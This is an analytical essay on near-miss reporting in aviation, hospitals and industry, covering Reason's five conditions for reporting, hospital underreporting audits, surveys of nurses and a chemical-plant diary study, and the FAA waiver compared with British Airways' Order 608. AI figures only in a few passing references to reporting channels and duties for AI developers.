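# Near-Miss Reporting in Safety-Critical Organizations: What Makes Staff Report, and What AI Developers Would Need

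## What a near miss is, and Reason's five conditions for getting staff to report it

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Airlines, hospitals, nuclear plants and chemical works all run systems for collecting and studying near misses. Most of these systems depend on staff to report what happened, because often nobody else knows that anything went wrong. In *Engineering a Safety Culture* (1997), the British psychologist James Reason set out five conditions that make people willing to report. Specialists in other fields have since borrowed from him. For example, *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) cites Reason in urging organizations that deploy AI to open near-miss channels that take little effort to use.

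### Two approaches to Dulles

In October 1974 a United Airlines crew was flying to Dulles airport, outside Washington, at night when the controller cleared them for the approach to runway 12. On the side-view drawing of the approach chart, the captain saw a minimum height of 1,800 feet at a point six miles out and descended to that height straight away. He had overlooked a higher minimum for the stretch they were flying. The plane landed safely. When the crew went over the chart afterwards, they realised they had been at 1,800 feet some 25 miles out, where the hills rise almost to that height.

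The crew reported the incident through an internal programme that United had started that January, with a promise not to punish pilots for what they reported. The airline then contacted the Dulles tower and asked several of its other pilots to read the chart, which they all did correctly. United saw no need to make recommendations to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, but sent a cautionary notice to its own pilots. NASA's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* points out that no method then existed for sharing the lesson with other airlines.

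Six weeks later, on 1 December, a Trans World Airlines (TWA) crew approached the same runway in cloud and received the same kind of clearance about 44 miles from the airport. "Eighteen hundred is the bottom," the captain said. On the way down he noticed a minimum of 3,400 feet on the chart, discussed it with the crew, and decided that it did not apply because the controller had already cleared them for the approach. Flight 514 hit Mount Weather, killing all 92 people on board. The FAA's *Boeing 727-231*, a history of the accident, describes how the chart could have misled them, since its side view gave no minimum beyond the six-mile point.

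TWA had already written to the FAA in 1970 about the wording of approach clearances, calling the situation potentially disastrous. At the public hearing after the crash, witnesses testified that pilots and controllers kept quiet about unsafe conditions because they feared punishment. The crash led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA has run for the FAA since 1976.

Accounts differ on whether the United crew noticed their mistake in flight. Mike O'Leary of British Airways and Sheryl Chappell of NASA, who helped to design and run reporting programmes at their organizations, wrote in *Early Warning* that the crew corrected it because the weather was good and they could see the mountain. According to NASA, the crew discovered it only after landing, and their own report to the airline fits that version. If so, they avoided the mountain by luck.

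### Near misses, incidents and accidents

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, because of chance, a safeguard or a timely recovery. A Scottish train driver had a near miss when the train slid one and a half coach lengths past a platform on a slippery rail, hurting nobody and breaking nothing. An incident is any safety-related event, harmful or not, so every near miss is also an incident. An accident is an event that causes serious damage or casualties.

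People in the field use these terms less consistently. In *Reporting and preventing medical mishaps* (2000), Paul Barach and Stephen Small reviewed 25 reporting systems outside medicine and found no fixed definitions across them. They define a near miss as identical to an adverse event (harm caused by medical treatment) in everything except the outcome. According to *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025), aviation databases use "incident" for precursors and near misses, as distinct from "accident".

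Hospitals often also separate near misses from no-harm incidents. The World Health Organization and the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality both sort events into near misses, no-harm incidents and harmful incidents. *Near Miss Reporting and Organizational Learning in Health Care* (As'ad, 2026) builds on their scheme by also recording whether the event reached the patient. A pharmacist who catches a wrong dose before it leaves the dispensary has had a near miss, but if the patient swallows the dose and comes to no harm, that is a no-harm incident. Under Barach and Small's wording, both would be near misses.

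Staff do not always know these distinctions. In interviews with nurses in Limpopo, South Africa, for *Exploring the knowledge gaps and reporting procedures for adverse events* (2026), a specialist nurse described a near miss as one type of adverse event, and a nurse manager thought the term referred to patients who nearly fall. A hospital's count of near misses therefore depends on how its staff understand the term.

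### Why safe organizations need near misses

Organizations that seldom have accidents get very little information from them. Reason (1998), in *Achieving a safe culture*, noted that the fatal accident rate in commercial aviation had stayed at around one per million departures for 25 years, and that at such rates year-to-year changes are mostly noise. At that rate, an airline with 100,000 departures a year should expect one fatal accident in a decade. An airline of the same size that was twice as dangerous would still have roughly one chance in seven of getting through the decade without any, and its managers could conclude from that record that they were doing well.

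Reason calls near misses "free lessons". He cites the Soviet nuclear industry as an organization that refused them. According to the engineer Grigori Medvedev, nuclear stations there did not notify one another of accidents for 35 years before Chernobyl, so no station could learn from another's accidents.

Barach and Small estimate that near misses happen 3 to 300 times as often as adverse events, which gives analysts enough cases to count. They add that people are more willing to talk when nobody got hurt, that investigators can study how the recovery worked, and that hindsight distorts the story less. The estimate is rough, since the top of its range is 100 times the bottom and it comes from three earlier publications on quite different subjects, one of them a study of a hospital's computerized sign-out system. It shows that near misses are far more common than harm, but it would be a mistake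 to use it to calculate the number of adverse events from the number of near misses.

Older ratios have the same weakness. Johnson's *Motivations for Incident Reporting* describes the best known, Heinrich's estimate of about 300 near misses for every accident in industry, and a later estimate of 600 by Bird, who analysed 1.5 million reported incidents. Johnson doubts that anyone can work out such figures reliably. When he tried to check them against US railway records, he found that the regulator had no dependable count of near misses.

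If near misses and accidents have different causes, studying near misses may lead an organization to prevent the wrong things. Barach and Small treat it as established that the causes are the same. Johnson is more careful. He cites preliminary data from the Dutch chemical industry that support this view, and an analysis by Wright of 165 confidential reports from Scottish railways that counts against it. Wright separated near misses from unsafe acts, in which staff undermined a safeguard without any immediate consequence. Technical faults made up about 21% of the causes behind near misses and 1% of those behind unsafe acts. Remote managerial and organizational factors made up 30% and 54%, respectively.

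This is a good reason not to pool all reports of harmless events. But Wright compared two kinds of harmless event only with each other, not with accidents, so her figures cast slight doubt on the main assumption without refuting it.

### Where reporting sits in Reason's model

Reason came to reporting by asking why some organizations are so much safer than others. He observed that in 1995 a passenger's risk of being on a flight with a fatal accident varied by a factor of 42 across the world's airlines, from 1 in 260,000 to 1 in 11 million, although the airlines flew much the same aircraft and trained their crews to similar standards. He attributed most of the difference to safety culture but offered no breakdown to support this, and differences in national wealth and regulation must account for some of it.

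Reason wanted a culture that managers could build. He held that shared practices shape an organization more than shared values do, and that managers can change practices. He saw a safety culture as in most respects an informed culture, where the people who run a system have current knowledge of what makes it safe or unsafe. It depends on four other cultures, among them a reporting culture, where people are prepared to report their own errors and near misses. In a flexible culture, control passes to the experts on the spot when the pressure rises. On a US aircraft carrier, for example, senior petty officers advise commanders and direct lieutenants during intense flying. In a learning culture, people are willing to act on what the reports reveal, which Reason thought was the hardest part to make work.

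The remaining one is a just culture. Its members trust the organization enough to give it safety information, and the organization encourages or even rewards this. Members also know which conduct is acceptable and which will be punished.

### The five conditions

Reason thought staff were reluctant to report their mistakes because reporting was extra work, they doubted that management would act, and they naturally wanted to forget the incident. He thought the biggest obstacle was distrust, and with it the fear that a report would bring reprisals or get colleagues into trouble.

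Some programmes had overcome all this, and he looked at two of them to find out how. One was ASRS. The other was the British Airways Safety Information System (BASIS), which the airline ran for its own staff. He relied heavily, as he said, on Chappell and O'Leary, and the five conditions are his summary of their practice. In his order they are:

1. Indemnity: protection from disciplinary proceedings, as far as this is practicable.
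2. Confidentiality, or the removal from reports of whatever would identify the person who wrote them.
3. Separation of the department or agency that collects and analyses reports from any body with the power to punish.
4. Feedback to the people who report, which should be quick, useful, accessible and easy to understand.
5. Ease of making the report.

Reason tied indemnity, confidentiality and separation to trust. Feedback and ease of reporting are meant to motivate people. These two address scepticism about reporting and the extra work it takes fairly directly, but none of the five conditions addresses the wish to forget the incident.

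The list therefore rests on accounts of two aviation programmes by the people closest to them. Reason judged the programmes' success largely by the number of reports they received. ASRS received more than 30,000 in 1995, and filings at British Airways more than tripled between 1990 and 1995. He did not compare them with programmes that had failed, though some existed. Reynard (1992), in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, traced aviation incident reporting back to the early 1940s and wrote that the hoped-for results had not materialized. Without that comparison, it is hard to know which of the five conditions mattered. Reason was nonetheless confident that the principles would apply in any field.

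Reason's 1998 paper again credits O'Leary and Chappell but lists only four features, leaving out indemnity. Trust is now "the single most important factor", and an organization earns it by first building a just culture. The paper still argues that staff should be able to report the vast majority of errors without fear of punishment, but it treats this as part of how the whole organization handles blame rather than as a feature of the reporting system. In 1997 Reason had described the other four features as important to the quantity and quality of reports, but in 1998 he described all of them as necessary for a system that people widely use.

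Barach and Small adapted the list for medicine, restoring indemnity under the name of immunity and adding a sixth item, sustained support from leaders. Their version gives Reason less independent support than it may appear to, because they cite him and follow his list almost item by item. Of the 12 reporting systems they tabulate, four gave reporters legal immunity, seven did not and one was unclear, while all 12 gave feedback. Reporting systems can evidently run without formal immunity, but these counts don't show how well they run without any protection.

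### Three kinds of reporting

The five conditions apply to near-miss reporting, which is easy to confuse with two neighbouring practices.

Mandatory reporting is a legal duty to tell a regulator about certain events, usually serious ones. It works best for events that are hard to hide, such as a crash. A captain who misreads a chart and lands safely may be the only person who could report it. For this reason, *Voluntary and Confidential Reporting* explains, the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for air travel, also requires states to run a voluntary system to collect what mandatory reports may miss. Companies can impose reporting duties too. British Airways required its flight crews to file air safety reports, then invited them to fill in a confidential questionnaire about the human side of the event. Barach and Small argue that all reporting is voluntary to some extent.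 In AI, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that legal duties to report are concentrated in the European Union, under its AI Act and the accompanying code of practice for general-purpose models.

Whistleblowing means disclosing suspected wrongdoing or danger, often to someone outside the normal chain of management. The United captain told his airline about his own mistake, through a channel the airline had built for that purpose. If he had told a newspaper that the FAA was ignoring warnings about approach clearances, he would have been a whistleblower. A whistleblower needs protection from retaliation for exposing others, while a near-miss reporter needs protection from discipline for his own error.

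Sending a report outside the company does not by itself make it whistleblowing. ASRS reports, for example, go outside the airline to a body that the regulator set up and the pilots' unions helped to shape. Near-miss reporting and whistleblowing can still overlap, most obviously when someone reports a hazard internally, hears nothing back, and decides to tell somebody else.

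## How much goes unreported, and the reasons staff give

Underreporting is the gap between the reportable events that happen and those that staff report. Auditors can't measure it from the reports alone, so they have to find the events some other way and then check which of them are in the reporting system. The Office of Inspector General of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG), which audits federal health programmes, has done this twice for American hospitals.

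### Two audits of American hospitals

HHS OIG published the more recent audit, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, in July 2025. It covered 770 patients discharged from hospital in October 2018 and insured by Medicare, the federal program that mainly serves people over 65. Reviewers for HHS OIG's 2022 report on harm in hospitals had already read these patients' medical records and found 299 events in which care harmed a patient, such as an infection after surgery or heavy bleeding from a blood thinner. The auditors then asked the hospitals whether each event appeared in their incident reporting systems or in any other system they used to watch for harm.

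Hospitals responded about 266 of the 299 harm events and had captured 94 of those 266, according to the companion memo, *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025). (CMS is the agency that runs Medicare.) From this sample, HHS OIG estimates that hospitals nationwide missed 49% of harm events. The auditors could not tell whether hospitals had captured another 16%, as Fierce Healthcare reported in *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. If hospitals missed all of those too, the total would be about 65%.

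The earlier audit, *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), used a similar method for patients discharged in October 2008. Staff had reported 40 of 293 events, and HHS OIG estimated that 86% went unreported nationally. Staff reported only 2 of the 18 events that ended in death or permanent disability. They reported every fall, a frequent focus of hospital safety campaigns, but only 1 of 17 events involving catheters, a common cause of harm.

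The drop from 86% to 49% is hard to interpret because the two figures measure different things. In 2012 the auditors counted an event as captured only if it was in an incident reporting system, which depends on somebody filing a report. In 2025 they also counted events that hospitals had picked up by other means. Fierce Healthcare reported that hospitals flagged 54% of the captured events by reviewing medical records and 40% through real-time monitoring of patients. Hospitals may therefore have become better at finding harm while their staff reported no more of it than before. HHS OIG writes only that hospitals "may have improved" in its overview *Adverse Events*. The 49% figure may also be too high, because the hospitals were answering in 2023 about events in 2018, and some may have lost the record of an event they once captured.

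Hospitals had not reported most of the events that they were legally required to report. Of the 94 captured events, 15 met the criteria for a mandatory report to the state or to a national infection register, and hospitals had reported five. One patient whose case went unreported had died after surgery for dying intestinal tissue was delayed by five days. When the auditors followed up, the hospital's staff could not confirm whether anyone had told the state. HHS OIG has also found that nursing homes failed to report 43% of the falls that caused major injury and hospitalization among Medicare residents, and that home health agencies failed to report over half.

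### Near misses

All these events harmed somebody. A near miss leaves much less evidence in a medical record, and often none, so this kind of audit cannot count near misses. Researchers usually have to ask staff what they saw and what they did about it.

In *Perceived reporting-system function, reporting barriers, and formal near-miss reporting*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied 2,200 operating-room nurses at a large hospital in Sichuan, China. About 70% of the nurses had seen at least one near miss in the previous 12 months, most often a mismatch in the count of instruments, sponges or needles. Of those 1,551 nurses, 69% had not formally reported any.

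That figure is a share of nurses, and the share of near misses that went unreported could be quite different. A nurse who saw eight and reported one counts as a reporter. Li and colleagues recorded the numbers only in bands (1, 2–5, 6–10 and more than 10), so they did not estimate the share of events reported. But even if every nurse saw the fewest near misses their band allowed and reported the most, the reports would cover only about 37% of sightings. These figures rely on the nurses' memory of a whole year, and two nurses may have seen the same event.

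### The reasons hospitals gave

The 2025 audit also asked hospitals why they had missed events. According to *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events* in Becker's Hospital Review, the most common explanation, given for 46% of the missed events, was that staff saw them as known complications or side effects rather than harm. For 20%, hospitals said the harm was difficult to distinguish from the patient's illness. For 16%, hospitals did not capture that kind of event as standard practice, and several required a report only when the patient died or suffered serious injury. Hospitals acknowledged that they should have captured 8%, and another 4% were discovered after the patient had gone home.

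In 2012 the auditors had asked administrators a slightly different question: whether they would have expected staff to recognise each unreported event as reportable. For 62% of all events, administrators said no. Often nobody had made a visible error, and the auditors concluded that staff commonly associate incident reports with mistakes. In other cases the harm was an expected side effect, minor, or so frequent that staff had grown used to it. For another 25% of events, administrators said that staff normally reported that kind of event, but suspected that they had been short of time or had assumed a colleague would do it.

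HHS OIG calculated that if staff had reported that 25%, the share captured would have risen from 14% to 38%. More than half of the harm would therefore have gone unreported even if staff had filed every report their administrators expected. Administrators at the 34 hospitals where staff had reported an event told the auditors that they wanted staff to report any harm at all, yet none of those hospitals kept a list of events that staff had to report.

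The Betsy Lehman Center, Massachusetts's patient safety agency, accepts that some staff keep quiet out of fear, or because reporting seems burdensome or pointless. But it concludes from the inspector general's work that "far more often" they do not recognise the harm or do not see it as reportable.

The audits are weaker evidence for this than they look, because the hospitals supplied the explanations. In 2012, administrators explained why someone else had not filed a report some two years earlier. Neither list of reasons includes fear, but a hospital has little motive to tell a federal inspector that its nurses are afraid of their managers, and many administrators would not know if they were.

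### What health workers say themselves

Fear is far more prominent when researchers ask staff directly. *Factors influencing patient safety incident reporting in African healthcare organisations* (Fekadu, Tobiano and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 51 studies covering 15,089 health professionals in 11 African countries. Fear of reprisal was the most common barrier. Staff were afraid of losing pay or their jobs, of colleagues thinking them incompetent, and of lawsuits or violence from patients' families. Managers in some hospitals judged the quality of the service by the number of incidents, which gave staff another reason not to report them. Some hospitals had no reporting system.

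Smaller reviews of nurses had similar findings. *Barriers to Incident Reporting among Nurses*, by Hamed and Konstantinidis, found that fear of negative consequences was the barrier nurses cited most, but only five studies met its criteria, all of them from Asia. *Experiences and Perceptions of Registered Nurses Who Work in Acute Care* (2025), a review of 16 papers, lists fear first among its themes.

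Some staff in these reviews stay silent for reasons other than fear. Some of the African health workers thought that only severe incidents were worth reporting, or that they had already learned all they could from a near miss. The review of acute-care nurses includes an Australian study based on interviews with 12 clinicians at a regional hospital. Only two had reported an error in the past year. All 12 thought that near misses were underreported, and some did not consider a near miss an error.

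*Factors Affecting Patient Safety Near Miss Reporting* (Alfayez, Althumairi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 20 health care studies and covered only near misses. It also found that lack of knowledge was a key barrier for individuals, along with negative perceptions of reporting. Organizational influences included a non-punitive response to reports, leadership support and how the hospital communicates about errors.

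Li and colleagues gave the nurses in Sichuan a list of seven barriers to reporting. The most common was fear of blame, which 63% agreed kept them from reporting, followed closely by lack of time (57%) and fear of damaging their working relationships (56%). Only 36% agreed that errors met with a fair, non-punitive response.

Many nurses evidently feel these pressures and report near misses anyway. On a five-point scale, nurses who had seen near misses but reported none scored the barriers at 3.56 on average, while those who had reported at least one scored them at 3.12, still slightly above the midpoint. Li and colleagues found a stronger link between reporting and nurses' views of the reporting system: whether they knew how to use it, found it easy, got feedback and thought it prevented harm. After adjustment for other differences between the nurses, a score one standard deviation higher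 on that scale was associated with roughly double the odds of having reported. The direction of cause is uncertain, since a nurse who has filed a report is more likely to know how the system works and to have had a reply.

### Doctors and nurses

Most of this evidence comes from nurses. More than half of the studies in the African review covered only nurses, and Hamed and Konstantinidis left out other professions on purpose. The available comparisons suggest that nurses report more than doctors. Nurses filed 31 of the 40 reports in the 2012 audit, and one of the African studies found that they reported more incidents than physicians.

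Neither finding gives a rate. Hospitals employ more nurses than doctors, and nurses spend more time at the bedside, so they would notice more events. To compare the two professions' willingness to report, researchers would need to know how many events each had seen, which the inspector general's audits do not record.

Doctors may also have reasons specific to their profession. Rebecca Lawton and Dianne Parker (2002) found that health professionals were more likely to report an adverse event when a patient came to harm or when someone had departed from a protocol, and that near misses were likely to go unreported. They suggested that this was because of the culture of medicine, its emphasis on blame and the threat of litigation.

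### Railways, building sites and cockpits

Outside health care, researchers have paid much more attention to the design of reporting systems than to the people who decide whether to use them. That was the conclusion of Tjerk van der Schaaf and Lisette Kanse of Eindhoven University of Technology when they searched the literature. Van der Schaaf and Kanse, in *Checking for Biases in Incident Reporting*, sorted the reasons they did find into four groups:

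- Fear of disciplinary action, or of embarrassment in front of other people.
- A belief that reporting is useless because management will take no notice.
- Acceptance of risk, where people see incidents as part of the job or feel sure that an accident will not happen to them.
- Practical obstacles, such as the time a report takes.

The third group of reasons comes up most often in manual work. A 1971 study of 2,000 shop-floor accidents found that workers regarded many incidents as part of the job. Ian Glendon (1991) described a "macho" culture in construction, in which men believed accidents happened to others. Even injuries go unrecorded in industry. Smith and colleagues (2001) compared the injuries in company records with those that workers described in interviews and questionnaires, and found clear differences. Van der Schaaf and Kanse do not give the size of that gap. Employers who pay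 bonuses for low injury counts give workers another reason not to report.

Elwell (1995) suggested that flight crews may leave their errors unreported because they are embarrassed or expect punishment, and that they are less likely to report an error that nobody else saw.

Van der Schaaf and Kanse knew of only one earlier study that had asked individuals why they would not report. In that study, Sharon Clarke (1998) gave British train drivers descriptions of 12 realistic incidents and asked how likely they were to report each one. For incidents they would not report, drivers could choose from six reasons: they would rather tell a colleague directly, such incidents were part of the job, they did not want to get somebody else into trouble, nothing would happen as a result, there was too much paperwork, or managers would take no notice.

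Clarke's list of reasons does not include drivers' fear for themselves. The incidents were dangerous situations, equipment failures and other people's errors, so drivers had less cause to fear discipline for reporting them. Her survey could therefore provide plenty of evidence about loyalty and disappointment with management, but almost none about whether drivers would report their own mistakes.

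### The diary study

Van der Schaaf and Kanse studied how people reported their own errors at a chemical plant in the Netherlands with 200 employees, plus temporary contract workers. The plant's near-miss system had been running for about seven years. Workers considered it safe because it guaranteed that nobody would be punished for a report, and they used it freely, filing about two reports a day. But when the researchers reanalysed 50 of the reports, they found very few in which people described their own errors. This puzzled them, because the reports covered failures that staff had corrected in time.

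They asked managers, safety staff and operators at the plant why this might be. Most thought that operators might be afraid or ashamed to report their own errors. They also suggested that operators might see no lesson in an event, think it unsuitable for the system, or feel no need to report something they had already dealt with.

The researchers asked everyone on one of the plant's five shift crews to keep a diary for 15 working days, split equally among morning, afternoon and night shifts. Each time operators realised that they had recovered from an error of their own, they filled in a small form describing the error, what it could have led to, who had noticed it and how, and what they had done about it. They also wrote whether they would have reported the event to the plant's own system and why, especially if they would not have. The form had no ready-made answers to choose from. The diaries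 were strictly confidential and separate from the plant's system.

Of the 24 operators, 21 took part, and they logged 33 recoveries, of which they would have reported three. They gave no reason for not reporting five of the other 30. For the remaining 25, the researchers identified 32 reasons, which two coders independently sorted into six categories. The coders agreed on 28 of the reasons and then settled the other four.

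The operators wrote that the confusing situation was already known, that the system was not meant for this kind of event, that they had made and corrected the mistake themselves, or that it had had no consequences. One had been too busy. None of the 32 reasons was fear or shame, which surprised some of the managers and safety staff, who had expected them to still play a part.

On average, operators rated the potential consequences of the unreported errors as just as serious as those of the incidents that staff normally reported. But they apparently judged an event by how it ended when deciding whether to report it. Only five of the 33 recoveries had any remaining consequences, each time a minor delay, loss or repair, whereas in the 50 earlier reports repair costs alone remained in 20 cases, and in 14 the hazard had persisted for some time.

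An operator who catches a slip naturally sees the problem as solved, but leaving it unreported discards the information that a near-miss system exists to collect. If operators on several crews are catching the same slip, the plant has a weakness, and someone will eventually fail to catch the slip. Only a person who sees all the reports can notice this pattern. Van der Schaaf and Kanse add that successful recoveries are worth studying in their own right because they show what enables people to correct errors.

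The crew logged 2.2 recoveries per shift in the diaries. If the other crews were similar and three crews worked each day, the plant's operators would have been catching roughly six or seven of their own errors daily, compared with two reports a day of all kinds.

This is a very small study of one crew at one plant, and the plant was unusually good at reporting. If fear had been behind one decision in ten, there would still be about a 7% chance that none of the 25 explained cases involved it. An operator who was ashamed of an error might also have left it out of the diary. However, van der Schaaf and Kanse report that operators told the researcher who collected the forms things they would not otherwise have shared with management.

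### Does trust change the reason for silence?

Together, the hospital surveys and the Dutch diaries suggest that staff who do not trust their organization say they keep quiet out of fear, while staff who trust it keep quiet because they see nothing in the event worth reporting. Only 36% of the Sichuan nurses expected a fair response to errors, and 63% cited fear of blame. The Dutch operators had a guarantee against punishment and never mentioned fear.

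The pattern is plausible but far from established. The two workplaces differ in country, industry and profession, and the researchers asked different questions in different ways. On a form, people need only tick a box to agree that "fear of blame prevents me from reporting", and they can agree with six other statements too. Someone explaining in their own words why they did not report a particular slip will probably mention something about the slip. Some of the difference between the nurses and the operators must come from how they were asked.

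| Source | Who explained the silence | What they were explaining | Could fear for oneself show up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHS OIG | Hospitals, replying to a federal audit | Specific harm events missing from their systems | Only if the hospital volunteered it |
| Li and colleagues | 2,200 nurses, anonymously | Their reporting in general, from a list of seven barriers | Yes, as one of the barriers on the list |
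| Clarke | Train drivers | 12 imagined incidents, from a list of six reasons | No |
| Van der Schaaf and Kanse | 21 operators, in confidence | Their own recovered errors, in their own words | Yes, if the operator chose to write it |

Staff can also be wrong about their own reporting. They commonly say that they report serious events and let minor ones go, but in both of the inspector general's audits, hospitals were no more likely to have captured the more serious harm than the temporary harm. Surveys record the reasons that people are aware of and willing to state, and people can't give a reason for not reporting an event they didn't notice. Audits do find those events, but they don't directly show what staff were thinking.

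A better test would be to ask the same staff the same questions before and after an organization earned their trust. Van der Schaaf and Kanse proposed a similar test, in which operators would keep diaries again after the plant had tried to persuade them that recoveries were worth reporting.

Another reading of the evidence is that the reasons come in sequence. Before a nurse can be afraid to report an event, she has to notice it, recognise it as something the hospital wants to hear about and think a report might do some good. Fear matters only for events that pass all three steps. An organization that removes fear will receive more reports of those events and then discover how many others went unreported for the earlier reasons. This fits the findings from the Dutch plant, where a guarantee against punishment had produced a steady flow of reports but few about operators' own errors. It also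 fits the African studies, in which some staff were afraid and others thought near misses weren't worth reporting.

### Futility and judgement

A simpler scheme, from Ethan Burris of the University of Texas at Austin, has only two reasons for silence, fear and futility. Futility is the belief that speaking up is safe but changes nothing. In Lean Blog's *Hospitals Still Miss Half of Patient Harm Events* (2026), the management consultant Mark Graban uses this scheme and says he thinks the 2025 audit points mostly to futility. Hospitals investigated only 17 of the 48 captured events for which the auditors had enough information, and only 11 of those investigations led to any improvement. Staff who see this may well conclude that reporting is a waste of time.

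But the reasons that hospitals gave the auditors do not show that staff had reached that conclusion. A nurse who takes an infection for a normal complication does not realize there is anything to report, which is different from giving up on the reporting system. The operators in the Netherlands were not disillusioned either, and nobody at the plant said that management systematically ignored reported risks. Both groups were judging the event itself. That judgement needs its own category, alongside fear and futility, because an organization could investigate every report and answer every reporter without changing it.

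None of Reason's five conditions specifies what staff should report, though staff might learn this over time from good feedback. In 2012, HHS OIG recommended that the two federal agencies responsible for hospital quality draw up a list of potentially reportable events, and both agreed. In 2025, the office was still asking the same two agencies for a common definition of harm.

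## Protection from punishment for people who report

Indemnity, the first of Reason's five conditions, spares people who report from certain punishments. Which punishments they escape depends on facts about the event, the person and the report, such as whether the error was deliberate and how soon the person reported it. Two organizations that both offer indemnity can still treat the same mistake differently, because they consider different facts or waive different punishments.

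### The American waiver

A pilot who breaks a US flying regulation may have to pay a fine or give up their licence for a while. The FAA waives both penalties for people who report the violation to ASRS, provided they meet four conditions. The current version is in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), an advisory circular numbered AC 00-46F:

1. The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
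2. It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of qualification or competence.
3. No FAA enforcement action has found that the person committed a violation in the five years before the event.
4. The person can prove that they sent NASA a written report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when they became aware of it or should have.

It can be hard to decide whether a violation was inadvertent. According to Rotor & Wing International, the standard reading until recently came from *Ferguson v. NTSB*, a 1982 case in which a federal appeals court held that an inadvertent act is not the result of a purposeful choice. On that reading, a pilot who misreads an altimeter acts inadvertently, but one who chooses to fly on because she wrongly believes she has clearance might not, even though she never meant to break a rule. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA) published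 an article for its members about this condition, *NASA's potentially complicating caveat*.

People who report accidents or crimes to ASRS lose their anonymity as well as the waiver. NASA tells people not to send such reports, and passes on any it receives with the reporter's name attached. In *Aviation Safety Incident Reporting*, Linda Connell, who later retired as director of ASRS, notes that officials often can't decide whether an event counts as an accident before the ten days for filing run out. The usual advice is "When in doubt, fill it out." A pilot who follows it may end up sending the authorities a signed account of an accident.

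The exclusion for lack of competence covers events that cast doubt on whether the person should hold a licence. *Advisory Circular AC 00-58 Self-Disclosure*, an article in the trade publication AviationPros, calls this exclusion the FAA's "ace in the hole", a convenient way to avoid forgiving anyone. It is mainly about a different programme, but it points out that ASRS has the same exclusion.

The ten-day limit can now also run from when the pilot discovers the violation. Earlier versions of the circular counted only from the violation, so a pilot who discovered a mistake two weeks later was already too late. Reporters prove they filed in time with a strip from the top of the form, which NASA stamps with the time and returns. NASA keeps no copy of the strip, so only the reporter can show that a report exists.

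### What the waiver leaves in place

The waiver removes the sanction, but the FAA can still investigate and find that the pilot broke the regulation, as the law firm Shackelford notes in *FAA Updates Aviation Safety Reporting Program*. That finding counts under the five-year condition, so a pilot who uses the waiver this year will not qualify for another until five years have passed. In the circular, the FAA promises only that it will not impose a fine or a suspension, and does not mention revocation, the outright withdrawal of a licence.

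A second protection does not depend on the four conditions. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* regulation, 14 CFR 91.25, forbids the agency to use ASRS reports, or information derived from them, in any enforcement action, except where they concern accidents or crimes. If a pilot tells NASA that he broke a rule on purpose, he gets no waiver, but the FAA still can't use his report against him. It can act only if it learns of the violation some other way, such as from a controller or a radar recording.

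The regulation is binding law, but the FAA states in the circular that its contents do not have the force of law. The promise to waive penalties is therefore agency policy, which the FAA can narrow, as it did in 1979.

### Order 608 at British Airways

British Airways required its flight crews to report safety events under their own names, so it could identify and punish anyone who reported. But it stated in Flight Crew Order 608, which Reason reproduces in *Engineering a Safety Culture*, that it would not normally start disciplinary proceedings over a reported incident. It would consider them only in rare cases where someone had taken risks that "no reasonably prudent employee with his/her training and experience would have taken".

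This rule depends mainly on how the person's conduct compares with that of a sensible colleague. The order sets no deadline and has no exclusion for accidents or for people with earlier violations. It also gives more protection than the American waiver, since an employee who faces no proceedings has no finding on record. But the company judges the conduct, and the word "normally" lets it make exceptions. So a British Airways pilot had to trust the managers who would apply the order, while an American pilot can check most of the FAA's conditions before filing.

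Reason recommends a similar comparison, the substitution test devised by Neil Johnston. Investigators ask whether someone else with comparable qualifications and experience would have acted differently, given how events looked at the time. If the answer is "probably not", blame serves no purpose. Investigators can also ask the person's colleagues whether they are sure they would not have made the same mistake.

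### One altitude error under both rules

Suppose a controller clears an airliner to descend to 11,000 feet. The co-pilot hears 10,000 and sets the autopilot to that height. The controller sees the plane go too low and orders it back up. Nobody is hurt, but the controller reports the deviation.

In 1975 the co-pilot of a Boeing 747 descending towards Nairobi misheard "seven five zero zero" as "five zero zero zero" and set the autopilot to level off about 300 feet below the airfield. The plane came out of the cloud little more than 200 feet above the ground, and the captain reacted just in time.

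Under the American rules, our co-pilot sends NASA a report four days later. The controller has already told the FAA about the deviation, so the regulation does not stop the FAA from acting. It finds that she broke a rule and would normally suspend her licence for, say, 30 days. She produces the stamped strip, the FAA confirms that she meets the other conditions, and she keeps flying, though the finding stays on her record.

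Under Order 608, the co-pilot files the report the airline requires. Her managers ask whether a prudent co-pilot with her training could have misheard the number. One clearly could, so they take no action against her.

Small changes to the story lead to different results:

| Change | FAA waiver | Order 608 |
|---|---|---|
| She reports on day 12, having known about the error from the start | No waiver, but the FAA still can't use her report | No proceedings |
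| The FAA found another violation three years earlier | No waiver | No proceedings |
| She descended early on purpose to save time | No waiver | Proceedings possible, if managers think no prudent co-pilot would have done it |
| The plane levels off sharply and a flight attendant breaks a leg | No waiver, and NASA passes on her report with her name | No proceedings, since her conduct is the same |

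In the last case the co-pilot has made the same mistake, but a serious injury makes the event an accident. Whether she keeps the American protection therefore depends partly on luck. Excluding accidents makes some sense for a programme that collects near misses, because investigators will look into an accident whether or not anyone reports it. The exclusion is harder to defend as a judgement of how much punishment she deserves.

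The two rules also bind different organizations. British Airways could not waive a regulator's penalty, and the FAA's waiver does not stop an airline from disciplining its own pilot. Someone who answers to both an employer and a regulator needs both to promise not to punish them.

### Why not forgive everything?

Reason thought that a blanket amnesty would be a mistake because a small proportion of unsafe acts are outrageous, such as sabotage, reckless rule-breaking and drug abuse at work. He argued that forgiving these would offend natural justice and make the organization less credible to its staff. He offered no evidence about what staff think, but a crew would probably not want to fly with a captain who had escaped punishment for being drunk.

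Reason also rejected the opposite policy of dismissing people for a single lapse. In *Alidair v Taylor* (1978), the English judge Lord Denning ruled that one failure is enough to justify dismissal in jobs where a small lapse can have very serious consequences. Reason replied that everyone makes mistakes, so employers who followed this logic would eventually have to sack every pilot.

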